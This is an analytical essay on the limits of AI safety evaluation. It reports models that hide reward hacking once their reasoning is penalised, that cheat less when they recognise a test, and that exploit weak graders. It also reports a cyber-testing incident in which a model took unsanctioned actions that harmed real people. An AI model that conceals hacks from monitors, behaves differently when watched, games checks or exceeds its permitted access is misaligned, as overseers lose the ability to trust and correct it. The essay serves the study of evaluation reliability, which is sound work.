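Google described a clear example in October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

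If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the original 100 were silent, compared with 46 of the 126. A developer who judged the model by its hacking-related language would have reported a 61% improvement while silent hacks quadrupled.

Correcting for the number of attempts would not have helped, because the problem arose within a single run. New tasks would not have helped either if the developer had kept counting the same words. Only a different measure, based on the solutions themselves, showed the increase. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the mentions to stop. But these were small runs, and the effect on a production model could be much larger or smaller.

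A score can also describe the model accurately and still be a poor guide to the product built on it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write deployed behaviour as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's weights, S is everything built around the model, such as its prompt, memory and tools, and C is the context, including who uses it and who supervises it. In their example, two medical systems use the same model. One passes on the model's first answer to a question about a drug interaction, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it answers. Testing the model alone cannot distinguish the two systems.

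In an experiment with three frontier models, a prompt asking for answers that users could check raised one model's score for giving such answers to the maximum and had no measurable effect on another's. So a developer who retrains a model cannot assume that the old system prompt will have the same effect.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also had coders examine 16 benchmarks, none of which scored whether an answer helps the user verify it. Most of the benchmarks in the main audit are general tests of chatbots, so this is weaker evidence about tests of deception or jailbreaks. Arena-Hard consists of prompts filtered from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The coders found that Chatbot Arena at least partly measured four of their eight aspects of interaction, and Arena-Hard only one. Replacement items may therefore not be "of the same kind" as the originals, even if they come from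 the same source.

### Models that recognise a test

Safety evaluations rely on models behaving in tests as they would in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell the two apart, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best.

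These figures depend on how researchers collect the real transcripts. Conversations written by Anthropic's Claude models tended to look more like real use, whichever model was judging. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in the judgements, enough to change the models' ranking. Li and colleagues corrected for part of this bias.

Repeated testing can select for models that recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves 40% of the time when it takes a situation to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of the test scenarios, the measured misbehaviour rate is 32%. If a new training method raises recognition to 80%, the measured rate drops to 8%. The developer sees a 24-point gain and keeps the method, although the model will behave as before in deployment. The gain would persist on any number of new test items that were equally easy to recognise.

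Changes in recognition this large do occur. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. It is less clear how much awareness changes behaviour. Knecht and colleagues (2026), as cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested.

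A more recent model gave a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a honeypot, a task with a tempting shortcut to see whether the model takes it. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative. The models were also told about the test, which is different from working it out themselves. Still, the result suggests that findings about older models may not apply to newer ones.

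Anthropic's audits look for awareness of being tested both inside the model and in what it writes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

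The missing information could greatly change the estimated rate of misbehaviour. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 2% of its transcripts, none of them among the 43% in which awareness influenced the model. If the other 57% are typical of real use, the true rate is 3.5%. If the model would have misbehaved in all of the 43% without that awareness, the true rate is 45%. Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it knows that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

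Hua and colleagues (2025), also cited in *A Calibrated Instrument*, tried to control for a model's recognition of tests by changing its internal activity. They trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations until it behaved in tests as it did with real users. The method is promising, but it requires access to the model's internals, which many outside evaluators lack. Hua and colleagues also knew how the model behaved outside tests because they had trained it to behave differently there. With an ordinary model, nobody can check whether the adjustment has revealed its natural behaviour or produced behaviour that occurs neither in ordinary tests nor in real use.

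Discarding the transcripts in which a model mentions a test is simpler but unreliable, because a model can distinguish a test from deployment without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that all the models it covers make this distinction internally, at least in some layers. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested. Declining was reasonable, but it left the developer with one fewer independent check.

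A developer can at least measure how often the model recognizes that it is being tested, under the baseline and under each leading method. If recognition rose along with the safety score, the gain is suspect. The developer should not then train the model to stop mentioning tests, because that could produce silent recognition, just as Google's penalty produced silent hacking.

### Failures too rare to see

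A model that fails seriously once in 1,000 uses has a good chance of passing a large test:

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

A model that fails an average of one test in 1,000 has about a 37% chance of passing 1,000 independent tests without a failure. If a developer trains ten such models and tests each one separately, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.63^10, or about 99%. A developer who discards the models that fail will almost always have one left to deploy, and it will be just as dangerous as the ones discarded.

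As in MacDermott's argument about pass rates, the value of a pass depends on how strongly it indicates that a model is safe. A perfectly safe model always passes this test, so it is only 2.7 times as likely to pass as the dangerous one. If the two kinds of model were equally common, a pass would raise the probability that a model is safe from 50% to 73%.

Correcting for the ten attempts makes the estimate more cautious but doesn't reveal the failure. If a single model chosen in advance passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.30%, with 95% confidence. A Bonferroni correction for ten models raises this limit to 0.53%. The true rate of 0.1% is well below both limits. At a million uses a day, it would mean about 1,000 serious failures daily.

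To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, a developer would need about three million independent tests with no failures. Most safety evaluations are far smaller. A perfect score on 200 items is compatible, at the same confidence level, with a failure rate of up to 1.5%. The items also need to be independent, and a thousand rewordings of one scenario would not count as a thousand independent tests.

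Testers can improve their chances of finding failures by testing where failures are most likely. If a set of difficult scenarios raised the failure rate from 0.1% to 5%, 59 tests would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. The testers would then know that the problem exists, but they could not tell how often it would occur in deployment without knowing how common such scenarios are. They also have to guess which scenarios to try, which was easier in the GPT-4o experiment because the experimenters already knew the model had been trained on insecure code.

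### Evaluations with the same blind spot

Developers usually try to cover gaps like these by running several evaluations. Suppose ten evaluations each miss a dangerous model 30% of the time. If their misses are independent, all ten will miss it about once in 170,000 cases. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten share an assumption that hides the danger, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%, more than 8,000 times as high. Adding an eleventh evaluation built on the same assumption would hardly reduce that chance.

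Correlation between attempts reduces selection inflation, but ten correlated evaluations give the developer much less evidence than ten independent ones.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect this problem to get worse as AI agents take over alignment research, even if none of the agents tries to sabotage it. They imagine ten papers by agents, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Someone who treats the papers as independent will conclude that scheming is very unlikely. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, the real probability is much higher. The overall conclusion would then be overconfident even if every paper were correct within its stated uncertainty.

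The papers could contain the same errors because the agents that wrote them share weights and training data, because human reviewers share biases, or because researchers reuse each other's methods and assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents' errors to be harder to spot than people's. Training on human approval teaches agents to avoid mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Some may be unlike anything a person would do. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test.

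Finance's methods for grouping related strategies would be of limited use here because they compare strategies in pairs. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two are correlated. The pattern of dependence can also change suddenly. If the conclusions of many papers depend on the assumption that models lack some ability, and a new model gains it, all those conclusions may fail together.

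In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this, since an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

The argument is plausible, but it depends heavily on how strongly the errors are correlated, which they do not measure. If the chance of a shared blind spot in the example were 0.1% instead of 5%, ten clean evaluations would still be strong evidence.

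One proposed experiment would measure part of this. Researchers would train models with known hidden behaviours against one of several detectors, then measure how much less the models misbehave and how well the other detectors catch the misbehaviour that remains. Suppose a model misbehaves 40% of the time before training and each detector catches 80% of the cases. Training cuts the true rate to 10%. If the other detectors still catch 80% of the remaining cases, they do not share the blind spot that training exploited, and they will correctly show a 75% reduction. If they now catch only 20%, they will show a 94% reduction, from 32% to 2%, and this exaggerated figure will be more convincing because the detectors agree.

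Google's accident resembled this experiment. Training pushed against open discussion of hacking, while the features of the solutions remained a useful detector.

### Whether researchers should optimise metrics at all

Some researchers conclude that alignment research should not revolve around metrics. In reply to Marks's essay on auditing, Richard Ngo argues that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people, and that metrics for alignment are bound to be bad. Ngo wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else does, instead of optimising someone else's metric. On this view, the most important advances change which questions people ask. For example, the theory of evolution solved problems in biology that nobody could have listed in advance.

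Marks agrees that bad metrics are worse than none, but defends one metric, the success rate of AI agents at finding flaws that researchers have planted in models. He argues that solving a problem nobody else can solve is good evidence that an insight is real. AI agents also make the test repeatable, because a new agent starts without knowing the flaw, while a human auditor who has learned what it is cannot search for it again without that knowledge. This makes measurement much easier, but it also lets the designer of the auditing tools test them on the same flaw again and again.

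Fabien Roger, another participant in the discussion, thinks small differences in this score matter little for now. He expects most tools to find a given flaw either almost always or almost never, so he cares about tools that make an obvious difference, not ones that raise an agent's success rate from 50% to 60%. If he is right, selection inflation is a minor problem for auditing, because luck will rarely make a useless tool look nearly perfect. The transfer gap would be a serious problem, because he also expects the same tool to perform very differently on different flaws. He thinks progress on one capability benchmark, by contrast, often comes with progress on others.

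The evidence so far supports using metrics, provided researchers have another way to notice when a metric has stopped working. Chen and colleagues' agents found real improvements by optimising benchmark scores, and the researchers could tell from other benchmarks when optimising a single one had failed. Ngo's objection is strongest for problems where no such check exists, as with a model that hides its aims from every test people know how to build.

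### Evidence that could narrow the gap

An additional evaluation is useful if it would fail for different reasons from the existing ones. In peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs on a benchmark of honeypots, compared with about 30% for the next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, Fable 5.2 cheated too. peralice tentatively concludes that it exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does and has mainly become better at avoiding recognisable traps. Adding more honeypots to the benchmark would probably not have revealed this.

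Developers can also combine tests of behaviour with measurements of a model's internal activity and reviews of real use. Agreement between methods this different is stronger evidence than agreement between ten sets of prompts, although these methods can also rest on the same mistaken idea of what to look for.

Testing an audit on models with planted flaws measures how often it finds a flaw that is known to be there. If the audit finds 18 of 20 planted flaws, its estimated detection rate for planted flaws is 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 70 to 97%. Suppose one model in ten has a serious flaw and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit also detects 90% of natural flaws, a model with a clean result has a 1.1% chance of being flawed. If it detects only 30%, the chance is 7.2%, not much lower than the 10% before the audit.

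So the value of a clean result depends on whether planted flaws are as hard to find as natural ones. Greenblatt doubts that they are. Current models don't reliably hide secret aims, so behavioural tests can easily expose those aims, but he does not expect such tests to work on the systems that worry him most. Planted flaws are at least becoming less work to create. Marks estimated in 2025 that building another model as good as the one in his team's test environment would take 1.5 to 3 person-months. At that rate, a set of 20 would still take 30 to 60 person-months.

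Incidents are the nearest equivalent to the later returns that economists used to check published predictors. One occurred when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

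That is 21% of runs, so the failure was not rare in this setting. Incidents like this can change a developer's overall assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raises the estimated risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in contexts that are hard to find.

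Incident reports cannot give a failure rate, because they cover only failures that somebody noticed and rarely record how many uses went well. They are mainly useful for checking evaluations. A developer can safely recreate the circumstances of an incident, run several earlier models in them and see whether the models with better safety scores behave better. Repeating this for dozens of incidents would begin to show which evaluations predict real behaviour. The developer should keep some of the recreated incidents sealed.

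This approach works only for failures that people can tolerate happening at least once. For the catastrophic failures that concern Bowkis and colleagues, developers would have to rely on milder incidents, and a model that behaves well when little is at stake may behave differently when it has a real opportunity to cause harm.
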